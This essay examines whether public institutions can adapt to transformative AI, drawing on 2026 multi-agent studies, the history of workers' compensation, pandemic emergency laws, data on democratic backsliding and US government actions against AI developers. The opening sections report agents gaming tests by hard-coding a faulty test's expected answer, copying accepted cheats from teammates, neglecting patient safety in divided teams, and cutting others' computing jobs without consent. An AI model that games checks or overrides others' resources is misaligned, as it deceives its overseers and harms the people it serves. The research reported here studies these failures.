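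Yang's cases are historical and the theory does not cover AI, but it helps identify who gains from each step of adoption, which Peterson's model leaves out. A government that hires an AI company to run its tax office solves a staffing problem but makes that company harder to refuse later. Reopening the contract to competitors every few years might work a little like the Chinese examinations. It would help less if every competitor ran its service on the same company's model.

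### Why good agents can make a bad team

Peterson treats AI reviewers as obedient, so the danger comes from whoever directs them. But a public office would use many agents, and agents that behave well alone may behave less well in a team. In an earlier study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, teams of agents acting as a consultancy or a software firm found more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent did. Three studies from the autumn of 2026 examine how this happens.

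In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

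In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' work, usually with a label saying whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw only honest work in the record, 4% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat. Cheating could also start without an example. When Vaid told lone agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that had an empty record and were not told this. Staff in a human office learn in much the same way, from the files their superiors have approved.

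Cheats still influenced other agents after being caught. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one also cheated. When a cheat had been accepted, adding a note that an audit had reversed the decision reduced copying from 96% to 68%. The effect of a warning from an honest teammate depended heavily on timing. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not labeled the cheat, but 82% did if the record showed it as accepted.

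Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission, or that they learn a working method from the record. Both are probably true, since the same code spread further when labeled "accepted" but still spread when labeled "rejected". The second explanation is more troublesome for an office, because publishing a rejected shortcut as a warning could teach people to use it.

Cheating spread between neighboring agents but did not last well. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six others. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, new agents given only written notes from agents exposed to a cheat behaved almost normally. An office staffed by AI agents might therefore clear a bad precedent by starting new agents with no record of it,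 which no office can do with human staff.

Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. However, about 80% of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Vaid also cites a 2026 study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a ranking from one task may not hold for another.

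Teams can also fail because nobody does a job that a single agent would have done. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked either one agent or a team of nine to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The software was supposed to catch 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, but it couldn't do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which brought the average to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide which goal to favor.

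Teams of the more capable models caught far fewer cases than a single agent running the same model. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, about 35 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 or less for two weaker models. But when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. An agency therefore could not assume that a team of agents would work well because it used the most capable model or had done well on a different task.

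The cause seems to be diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group assumes that somebody else will deal with a problem. A manager agent divided the sepsis task among eight programmer agents, which tended to finish their own parts and leave the software as a whole to others. Srinivasan and colleagues used another AI model to check whether any agent had tested the complete software, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. These three behaviors accounted for 84% of the gap. On the news task, these behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

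Neither having agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety document and appoint one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the software. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's choice as the standard, which a finance ministry might dispute. Their clearest finding is that dividing the work changed the decision. Whether it made the decision worse depends on how one weighs money against missed cases, though few hospitals would accept a drop of 59 points.

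### One agent for everyone, or one each

The agents in those teams shared a goal, but people who deal with a public office often want different things. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared one shared coordinator with teams in which each person had their own agent. They used 77 scenarios in four settings: a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, group bookings and a queue for software changes.

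In the budget scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers shared too little computing power for all their jobs. Coordinators running Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible value, while teams of agents running the same model achieved 30%, or 7% when the agents could not communicate. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. By contrast, some OpenAI and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent.

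The clinic is closer to a public service. Urgent patients needed same-day appointments on a full calendar, so an agent had to move a routine patient and then rebook that routine patient. When each patient's information arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams succeeded 70% of the time and the coordinator 85%. In 80% of the teams' failures, some agent had every relevant fact by the end, so lack of information was usually not the reason. With firmer instructions to book first and to act on information from any caller, the teams' success rate across all the clinic scenarios rose from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%.

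Different remedies worked in different settings. A team lead helped with the computing budget, but giving one agent sole control of the checkout did almost nothing for group bookings. Agents making group bookings often committed before reading a message they had already received. Blocking the booking until the agent had read its messages rescued 73% of failed Opus 5 attempts, compared with 46% for retrying alone.

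The experiments provide some evidence that having one coordinator handle everyone's claims would be more efficient, but the coordinator in them had no interests of its own and took no orders from a minister. A separate agent for each citizen could contest decisions on that citizen's behalf, which is worth some loss of efficiency if the coordinator might one day serve a hostile executive. The clinic results suggest that this loss may be avoidable.

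Separate agents may still behave too much alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to spread their requests across shared resources to complete up to eight jobs. Groups running one OpenAI model completed an average of 5.1 jobs when all nine agents had the same number in their instructions, and 7.3 when each had a different number. A Google model improved in a similar way, while a third model made the same choice regardless of the number. Human officials differ without anyone planning it, but an office staffed by copies of one model might have to introduce such differences deliberately. Peterson also warns that a trick that works on one shared system may work on many.

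### From test teams to public offices

The remedies in these studies are ordinary organizational rules, such as making someone responsible for the whole result, checking work before approving it, and reading the file before deciding. An agency could add them to its existing procedures without a new statute. This is modest evidence that offices staffed by AI could bend, provided agencies test whole teams of agents on the actual job, because testing one agent at a time would have missed most of the failures.

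Some of the remedies would also make Peterson's problem worse. A safety lead that can change any part of a system is useful under a government that wants safety, but a later government could replace that one agent, or rewrite its instructions, far more easily than it could win over a department. To prevent this, somebody outside the executive, such as a court or an independent auditor, would need to control the agent's appointment.

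Vaid and Peterson independently give similar advice about secrecy. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes tests that the agents can't see, and Peterson wants to limit what insiders learn from the review process. Public law restricts how far an office can follow this advice. For example, a tax agency can hide what triggers an audit, but taxpayers are entitled to know the rules that determine what they owe.

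None of the three studies ran human teams on the same tasks, so they do not show that AI offices would be worse than the human offices they replaced. Psychologists first described diffusion of responsibility in people. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Every task also had one faulty test and a clear rule about it, whereas officials often disagree about whether a rule is faulty. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. Paliskara and colleagues used AI judges to decide whether an agent had made up a claim or had consented to losing its job's resources, and did not check those judgments against human ones.

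The tasks were also short, and nobody in them had power to lose. A real office faces elections, budget cuts, lawsuits and new ministers over many years. Its human staff can strike, testify or take documents to a newspaper. Peterson lists leaks and refusals among the things that can disrupt an executive's plans. An experiment without human staff cannot measure how much of that protection a government loses by replacing its staff with AI.

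## What history and cross-national data show about survival and breakdown

Institutions have to adapt while people sue, strike, protest and vote. American law on workplace accidents took about a generation to adapt, and records show who bore the losses in the meantime.

### Workplace accidents

In the late nineteenth century, an American hurt at work could usually collect damages only by proving that the employer had been negligent. *Compensation for Accidents before Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) describes three defenses that could defeat even a good claim. The employer could argue that the worker had known and accepted the danger, that a fellow worker had caused the accident, or that the injured worker had also been careless. Under the second defense, a miner hurt by a falling roof was unlikely to get anything if the man beside him had propped it up badly.

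From about 1885 to 1910, most reformers tried to improve this system without replacing it. *The Timing of Workers' Compensation's Enactment in the United States* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) describes their efforts in Washington State. Legislators there introduced bills on employers' liability at every session from 1895 to 1909 but passed none of those designed to weaken the three defenses. The state supreme court weakened them instead. In 1902 it ruled that an employer who left out a safeguard required by law could not claim that the worker had accepted the danger. In 1905 the legislature softened the factory inspection law to require "reasonable" safeguards instead of "proper" ones, but the court then held that a reasonable safeguard was whatever was necessary to prevent accidents. An accident was now almost enough to prove that the employer had broken the law. The judges had turned a factory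 inspection rule into a rule about who pays for injuries. The number of employers' liability cases before them rose from 6 in 1904 to 53 in 1910.

Other states went through similar changes, some through their courts and some through new laws.

| United States, excluding railroad accidents in the first two rows | 1900 | 1911 |
|---|---|---|
| States whose laws limited employers' defenses | 7 | 23 |
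| State supreme court cases about workplace accidents | 154 | 490 |
| Premiums for accident and employers' liability insurance (1967 dollars) | $63.7 million | $225.3 million |

Employers could no longer predict what an accident would cost them. Many wanted to offer fixed benefits to workers who gave up the right to sue, but courts refused to enforce such contracts if they were signed before the accident, and 28 states had written that rule into law. The rule kept workers from giving up their rights for too little money, but it also blocked an agreement that both sides came to want.

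Workers' compensation made that bargain by statute. Employers paid set benefits for any injury at work, whoever was at fault, and workers lost the right to sue for negligence. The American Federation of Labor endorsed the idea in 1909 and the National Association of Manufacturers in 1911. Courts resisted at first, and on March 24, 1911, New York's highest court struck down the compulsory law the state had passed in 1910. The next day, a fire at the Triangle garment factory in New York City killed 146 people. New York amended its constitution and passed another compulsory law in 1913. Most other states avoided the constitutional problem by letting employers choose whether to participate, but took the three defenses away from those that stayed out. By 1920, 43 states had adopted a law, and Mississippi became the last to do so in 1948.

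Injured workers and their families bore most of the cost of the delay. In the samples Fishback and Kantor collected, about 43% of families of men killed at work received nothing from the employer. Counting those families, the average payment was about 56% of one year's earnings, while the men's lost future wages were worth ten to twenty times their annual pay. A lawsuit could take four years, and the witnesses often worked for the company being sued. In a 1914 Pennsylvania sample, two thirds of the families spent more because of the accident than the employer paid them.

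The new laws gave the families of workers killed on the job benefits worth two to eight years' earnings. According to a review of Fishback and Kantor's book published by the Independent Institute, an American think tank, only 3% to 15% of victims would have done better under the old system. But Fishback notes in an overview of the program's history that non-union workers in effect paid for their own benefits through lower wages. The laws also left out farm workers, domestic servants and many employees of very small firms, and in 1940 they covered about three quarters of the country's wages.

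The old negligence law had also hidden the scale of workplace injuries from legislators who asked whether it was working. Workers who expected no money had little reason to report an injury and some reason to keep quiet. Comparisons in Fishback and Kantor's *Appendixes* (2000) show that state labor bureaus received two to ten times as many reports of serious nonfatal accidents once compensation began.

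States with more dangerous industries did not adopt workers' compensation sooner. A law limiting employers' defenses raised the chance of adoption by 7.9 percentage points a year, other things being equal, and union strength mattered more than any other factor Fishback and Kantor measured. So reform came once lawsuits and unions had made the old system expensive and unpredictable for employers as well as workers. The courts' conversion of negligence law helped bring about its displacement. These small steps added up because workers could sue over injuries and form unions.

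### The pandemic laws of 2020

In early 2020 governments had weeks to respond to COVID-19. The table lists some of the main steps in three countries.

| Date in 2020 | Step | Legal basis | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 31 | The US health secretary declared a public health emergency. | Existing public health law | Ended May 11, 2023 |
| March 13 | The US president declared a national emergency. | National Emergencies Act of 1976 | Ended April 10, 2023 |
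| March 17 | The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, announced that it would buy companies' short-term debt. | A clause dating from 1932 | Ended March 31, 2021 |
| March 25 | The UK Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act. | New law | Most temporary powers lapsed in March 2022 |
| March 26 | The UK health secretary issued lockdown rules for England. | Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984 | Last domestic restrictions ended in February 2022 |
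| March 27 | The US Congress passed the CARES Act, worth about $2.2 trillion. | New law | Most of the aid ended by late 2021 |
| March 30 | Hungary's parliament let the government rule by decree with no end date. | New law | Repealed in June 2020, then partly replaced |

In the COVID-19 pandemic, presidents, ministers and central banks acted first, mostly using powers they already had. Legislatures followed within about two weeks, and in the United States their largest contribution was money. The Senate passed the CARES Act 96 to 0. Congress moved very fast, but it was largely paying people and firms through existing agencies and banks.

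The health secretary imposed England's lockdown under the 1984 act, not the new Coronavirus Act, as many people assumed. Parliament had updated the 1984 act in 2008, partly because of the SARS outbreak a few years earlier. Lawmakers had therefore added the most important power of 2020 twelve years in advance, without knowing which disease it would be used for. The House of Commons did not approve the lockdown rules until May 4, more than five weeks after they took effect. In December 2020 the Court of Appeal confirmed that the minister had been entitled to make them.

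The hastily drafted powers caused more trouble. Prosecutors in England and Wales reviewed the first 44 charges under the Coronavirus Act and found that all of them were mistaken, mostly because the police had used a power over potentially infectious people against people not suspected of being infectious.

US officials stretched old powers further than British officials did. In September 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention banned many evictions nationwide under a 1944 law against the spread of disease. The Supreme Court ended the ban almost a year later, reasoning that the law did not authorize it because the measures it listed were ones like fumigation and pest control. Another part of the 1944 law let officials keep out people who might carry disease. Two administrations used it to expel migrants more than 2.5 million times, and continued long after most restrictions on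 ordinary life had ended. Conversion let officials act quickly, but it also let them use a health emergency for purposes that Congress had never voted on. Courts could take a year or more to stop them, and might not stop them at all.

Governments eventually gave up most of these powers. The Coronavirus Act had a two-year limit and required the Commons to vote on it every six months. In the United States, the national emergency lasted three years before Congress voted to end it. Germany's government moved €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund, but the Constitutional Court voided the transfer in November 2023. In a backlash, many American states cut back the powers of governors and health officials, which may leave them slower to act next time.

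Hungary is the exception. Its parliament repealed the decree powers in June 2020, but on the same day it passed another law that let the government declare a medical emergency and issue decrees again. In May 2022 parliament amended the constitution to allow a state of emergency over a war in a neighboring country, and the government declared one the same day. Hungary and Britain had passed their original emergency laws within a week of each other, but Britain's had an end date, and the British government could not count on parliament's support.

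The 2020 pandemic response is encouraging because it showed that democratic institutions can act within weeks. But everyone could see that emergency, nearly everyone wanted it to end, and governments had strong economic reasons to lift the restrictions. A government would have less reason to give up its emergency powers if AI gave it a permanent advantage over its critics.

### How long constitutions last

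Most written constitutions do not last long. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) recorded every constitution they could find in an independent state since 1789, excluding the United Kingdom. Of the 792 they found, governments had replaced 518 and suspended 82, and 192 were still in force. The average lifespan was 17 years overall, 32 in Western Europe, 12.4 in Latin America and 10.2 in Africa. Half were gone by age 18, equivalent to a constant risk of about 4% a year, and only 19% were likely to reach age 50.

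A constitution can end without a break in how the country is governed. Elkins and colleagues found that only about half of all constitutional replacements came within three years of a change of regime. The Dominican Republic went through 29 constitutions, the most of any country, while its government stayed authoritarian for most of that time. Chile, by contrast, kept the constitution commissioned by its dictator, Augusto Pinochet, and amended it heavily as the country became a democracy.

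Elkins and colleagues trace most constitutional replacements to a leader who wants more power than the constitution allows. Such a leader can accept the limits, change them by amendment or reinterpretation, or discard the document. Judges cannot stop a determined leader by force. Enough citizens and officials must resist together, and each of them would be foolish to resist alone. A clear text helps because everyone can see at the same time that the leader has exceeded the limits. If the constitution is easy to amend, the leader may also find it simpler to change it than to replace it.

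To test the second idea, they needed to measure how easy each constitution was to amend. They first estimated how each part of the amendment procedure, such as the size of the required majority, affected the chance of an amendment in any given year. From this they predicted how often an otherwise average country would amend its constitution under each set of rules. They used this prediction instead of the actual number of amendments because political turmoil might cause both amendments and replacements. They then added it to a model of constitutional survival that also included wars, coups, ethnic divisions and other risks, using data on 185 countries.

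A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had an estimated 70% chance of reaching age 50, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder. Constitutions that let courts review whether laws were constitutional had a 43% lower risk of replacement in any year, while a coup roughly doubled the risk. Longer and more detailed constitutions lasted longer, although Elkins and colleagues had expected detail to make them less adaptable.

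There are several reasons not to rely on the 70% and 13% figures. Countries that agree on a flexible constitution may simply be less divided in ways the data do not capture. Elkins and colleagues also filled in missing data with averages, and their final margins of error leave out the uncertainty in their measure of amendment ease, so the results look more precise than they are. In 2015, Ginsburg and Melton re-examined amendment rules in 790 constitutions and found that the formal rules did not reliably predict how often countries amend. They suggested that a country's habits matter more. If so, loosening an old constitution's formal amendment rules might do little.

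The data also count a constitution as surviving when a president has it amended so that he can run again, as happened in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia. Those constitutions survived because the presidents got what they wanted through the proper procedure. In Venezuela, Hugo Chávez replaced the constitution in 1999 and also extended the presidential term. Voters in the first three countries did not necessarily keep more control over their leaders than Venezuelans did just because their constitutions survived. The data also leave out changes made outside a written constitution, like those that slowly remade Britain's House of Lords.

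Elkins and colleagues point out that a rigid constitution can work well if it suits its society and little changes, but may do badly when change is fast. Germany's constitution of 1871 devoted 11 of its 78 articles to railroads and the telegraph. An AI clause written in 2026 could become outdated much faster than those articles, but a rule about who may dismiss a minister does not depend on the technology the minister uses.

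### When elected leaders dismantle democracy

The political scientist Nancy Bermeo argued in *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) that counting coups was no longer enough to track threats to democracy. Open coups, seizures of power by sitting presidents and blatant fraud on election day had become less common since the Cold War. Instead, elected leaders were weakening the courts, the press and the opposition one law at a time, often with a majority in parliament. Bermeo called this executive aggrandizement. Leaders also tilted elections well before voting day, for example by keeping rivals off the ballot or filling the election commission with allies.

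Each step may be legal and look minor, so opponents have trouble agreeing on when to resist. Many of these steps also involve layering or conversion, methods also used to build workers' compensation and strengthen American civil rights law.

The most widely used figures on how such episodes end come from V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg that asks thousands of experts to score countries on features of democracy. In a January 2025 policy brief, V-Dem counted 99 episodes of substantial decline that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023, 64 of them since 1994. According to the brief, roughly 80% of the episodes ended in breakdown, meaning the country became an autocracy.

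The brief's own counts give a range around that figure. Democracy survived in 9 of the 84 decided episodes and broke down in 75, or 89%. Another 15 were still undecided, and if all of them ended well, the breakdown rate would fall to 76%. Survival has become somewhat more common, rising from 1 of the 35 episodes before 1994 to 8 of the 49 decided ones since.

These percentages overstate the danger of the early stages. V-Dem scores electoral democracy from 0 to 1 and counts an episode only once small yearly declines add up to more than 0.1. A country that stops declining after losing 0.08 is not counted, so the data omit many of the most successful defenses. Capoccia and Kelemen warned about this same omission of near misses. V-Dem also reports that 54% of democracies had experienced no such episode since 1994. The 80% is therefore the risk for a democracy that has already been declining for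 some time.

Breakdown often isn't permanent. V-Dem found that 46% of the episodes of democratic decline ended in a U-turn, in which democracy collapsed and then returned to about its earlier level. On average, countries stopped the decline within about five years of its start. No country, with the possible exception of Bolivia, recovered its earlier level of democracy once the episode had lasted more than ten years. Independent courts, fair elections, united oppositions and mass protests featured in most of the successful reversals.

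Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, dispute the optimism that some people draw from these recoveries. They examined about twenty countries on each side of 1994 that had gone from democracy to autocracy and back. Before 1994, more than 80% of the recoveries lasted at least five years. After it, only those in Malawi and Mali did, and both countries had stopped being democracies by the sixth year. V-Dem's brief named Zambia as a recent recovery, but by the end of 2025 V-Dem classed it as an autocracy again, though a borderline one. Bianchi and colleagues also point out that more than half of all U-turns since 1900 began and ended in countries that were not democracies. Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024), in *When Autocratization is Reversed*, apply the term to any decline followed closely by a linked recovery, so the warning is fair. It is less damaging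 than the evidence on durability, because the 46% covers only episodes that started in democracies.

Part of the explanation is that a defeated leader's appointees and laws remain in place. Poland's Law and Justice party lost power in 2023, but an allied president and judges the party had appointed to the Constitutional Tribunal blocked many of the new government's reforms. A new government can follow the correct procedure and leave its opponents' appointees in office for years, or it can force them out and weaken the rule of law. Winners are also tempted to keep the extra powers they inherit. Bianchi and colleagues describe this in Zambia, where President Hakainde Hichilema, once jailed by his predecessor, stalled on reform and restricted the opposition.

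According to the latest figures, in *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), 44 countries were becoming less democratic at the end of 2025, down from a peak of 50 in 2021. Of the 44, 28 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those had already ceased to be democracies. The fall from 50 is not necessarily an improvement, because a country also leaves the count when it becomes a stable autocracy, as Russia and Türkiye did. The figures predate the April 2026 election in Hungary, which had declined the most among the countries that were stable before their decline began.

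The United States shows that a democracy's recovery may not last. In January 2025, V-Dem listed it with Brazil and Poland as a democracy that had recently avoided breakdown. Fourteen months later, Nord and colleagues reported that it had lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in more than 50 years, although they still counted it as an electoral democracy and found its elections largely unaffected. Its score for Congress's ability to constrain the president had fallen by a third in one year. Since 2000, only six countries had seen a larger one-year fall in overall liberal democracy, five after military coups and one after a president suspended parliament. If these scores are right, an elected leader can weaken democracy as much in one year as others did in about a decade. Courts and voters would then have much less time to respond than they would during the slow erosion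 Bermeo describes.

Andrew Little and Anne Meng question the scores in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They looked at facts that need less judgment, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little sign of a worldwide decline in democracy over the previous decade. They suggested that the experts scoring countries may have become more pessimistic or stricter. V-Dem's researchers have replied that leaders now do damage in ways that simple counts miss, as Bermeo's account would also predict. Both could be partly right, and a measure based on election losses would be late to detect a leader who is still preparing to rig an election.

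The size of the democratic decline also depends on how it is measured. Kaufman (2025) cites Daniel Treisman's finding that liberal democracies fell from 24% to 19% of countries after 2010, while the share of democracies of all kinds stayed close to a record high. Kaufman concludes that outright collapse has been far from catastrophic, but adds that such counts miss many declines that stop short of it. Nord and colleagues find that the average country is as democratic as in 1995, but that the average person lives under a level of democracy last seen in 1978. They also report that 74% of people live in autocracies, a figure that would fall to about 56% if India, whose classification is disputed, counted as a democracy.

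For anyone trying to protect an institution, timing matters more than these disputes. Even by the optimistic figures, resistance seems to work best within one electoral cycle, before the government has replaced the judges and election officials who could stop it.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

In all of this evidence, people did the adapting. Factory machines injured workers, but people heard the lawsuits that followed. The pandemic sent officials home, but most of them kept working. Elkins and colleagues' account of why constitutions hold assumes that citizens and officials can act together to refuse a ruler's demands, and the democratic recoveries V-Dem recorded depended on judges, election staff and crowds. Even rulers with oil money needed such people, but a ruler with enough AI might not.

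That makes the rates hard to apply to governments that use transformative AI. In the historical data, 46% of declines ended in a U-turn when soldiers and clerks could refuse orders. The figure could be far lower for a state that had automated much of their work, or higher if AI helped an opposition to organize or made abuses easier to document. Statistical adjustment can't settle which is more likely, because no government in the data had automated this work.

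Institutions that survived or reformed are also over-represented in the historical record. State commissions that were considering a new law gathered most of the figures on families of workers killed on the job, including those in New York, Minnesota and Illinois. There is no comparable sample from Mississippi, which had no workers' compensation law until 1948. Workers' compensation is itself a favorable example. Fishback and Kantor note that reformers in the same years also sought unemployment insurance, old-age pensions and public health insurance, but failed to get them. Someone who studied only workers' compensation would conclude that American institutions had adapted to industrial work within a decade, even though workers who lost their jobs in 1920 still had no public unemployment insurance.

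The American states also had time to copy one another, an advantage that AI may take away. Later adopters could watch what happened to wages, premiums and court challenges in New York or Ohio before they wrote their own laws. Mistakes in one state were not fatal to the others. Lawmakers can still learn this way if AI reaches different places and sectors at different times, but not if the same few systems arrive everywhere within months.

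## The United States: existing legal powers turned to AI

As in the pandemic, American officials responded to advanced AI in 2026 mostly with powers they already had. Within ten months, and without a new act of Congress, they barred an American AI company's products from Pentagon work, forced two of the most capable models off the market for almost three weeks, delayed the general release of others, and persuaded six companies to hire outside auditors.

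### A contract dispute at the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and the two sides later disputed its terms. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a "supply chain risk", and he formally designated it one on March 3. No American company had received that label before, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

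Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, which led to two court cases. Anthropic challenged his use of one in a federal court in California. Challenges under the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. That act covers the risk that somebody will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system to disrupt it.

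The courts ruled that Hegseth had acted unlawfully under one statute but lawfully under the other. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on all but one of its claims, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company. On September 25 the Washington court upheld Hegseth's other designation by two votes to one, but Lin's ruling stayed in effect. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority decided "manipulate" did not require a bad motive, so even a supplier that openly enforced limits on its product could be a risk. CCIA represents technology companies and dislikes the ruling. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's dissent, which argued that Congress had not meant "a contractor's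 honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

Soldiers can refuse an order. If AI replaced them, a supplier's limits on its software might restore some of that protection. But a government can reasonably object to an unelected company such as Anthropic deciding which lawful operations the military may carry out. On June 5 Trump signed a directive that, according to Chatham House, told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Congress could still write the same limits into law, which would bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied it.

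### The order of June 2 and the letter of June 12

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of companies and agencies access to Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company wanted them to repair their systems first. Trump responded on June 2 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

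Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that this period ends when the model goes to trusted partners, though it is often described as a 30-day review before public release. The order doesn't define those partners or limit how long they may have the model to themselves. It also doesn't cite a statute that would let officials compel anyone to take part.

Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department nonetheless ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

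*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone build a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the partner had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which other public models could also find. The Council on Foreign Relations reports another theory, that Anthropic had angered the White House by sharing a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company.

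### Whether using a model counts as an export

Export controls normally stop people from sending sensitive goods and knowledge abroad. The Commerce Department runs them through the Export Administration Regulations, whose legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations also cover some transfers inside the United States. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. A chip company may need a license to show a design to one of its own engineers in Texas if that engineer is a foreign national.

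The department can impose such a requirement by notifying a company in a private "is informed" letter that it now needs a license for a certain kind of transaction. The requirement applies immediately, without a public draft or comment period. Officials have often used these letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), an order as broad as the one to Anthropic was unprecedented.

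It is doubtful that using a model remotely is an export. A user sends a question to a model running on Anthropic's computers and receives an answer, but the weights stay on those computers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that in 2016 Commerce said potential access to technology is not a release, and that Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to foreign remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

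The deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Commerce could argue that access to a model gives away more than it seems to, because a rival can ask the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. But if the possibility of reconstructing source code doesn't make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make an answer from Claude one.

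Rozenshtein suggests a better argument, which is that a model's answer could itself be controlled technology if it contained the information needed to build a cyberweapon. That would justify controls on dangerous answers, but Commerce required a license for the models as a whole. One provision it cited concerns military intelligence in a few countries, such as Russia and China, so it doesn't justify denying access to an accountant in Canada.

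The Biden administration had written a rule that put model weights on the export control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. Even that rule would not have covered ordinary users' access to a model, because they never receive the weights. A legal technology company sued over the June 12 letter on June 23, but Commerce lifted the letter's restrictions a week later, so a court had little time to decide whether access to a model is an export.

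### From the letter to the accord

The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions in stages. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" now allowed certain American companies and agencies, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The department removed the remaining restrictions on June 30, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

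Also on June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to "a small group of trusted partners" whose names it had shared with the government. The company said the government had requested this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it bad news. No letter or license requirement forced OpenAI to agree, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

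Nobody outside the government could find out what a model had to do to pass. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the administration itself did not seem to know. Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but kept it secret. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes authoritarianism, sued for information about it (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). A coalition letter dated September 9 and published by the advocacy group ARI asked Trump to release the framework (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). In early November the administration was still refusing, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

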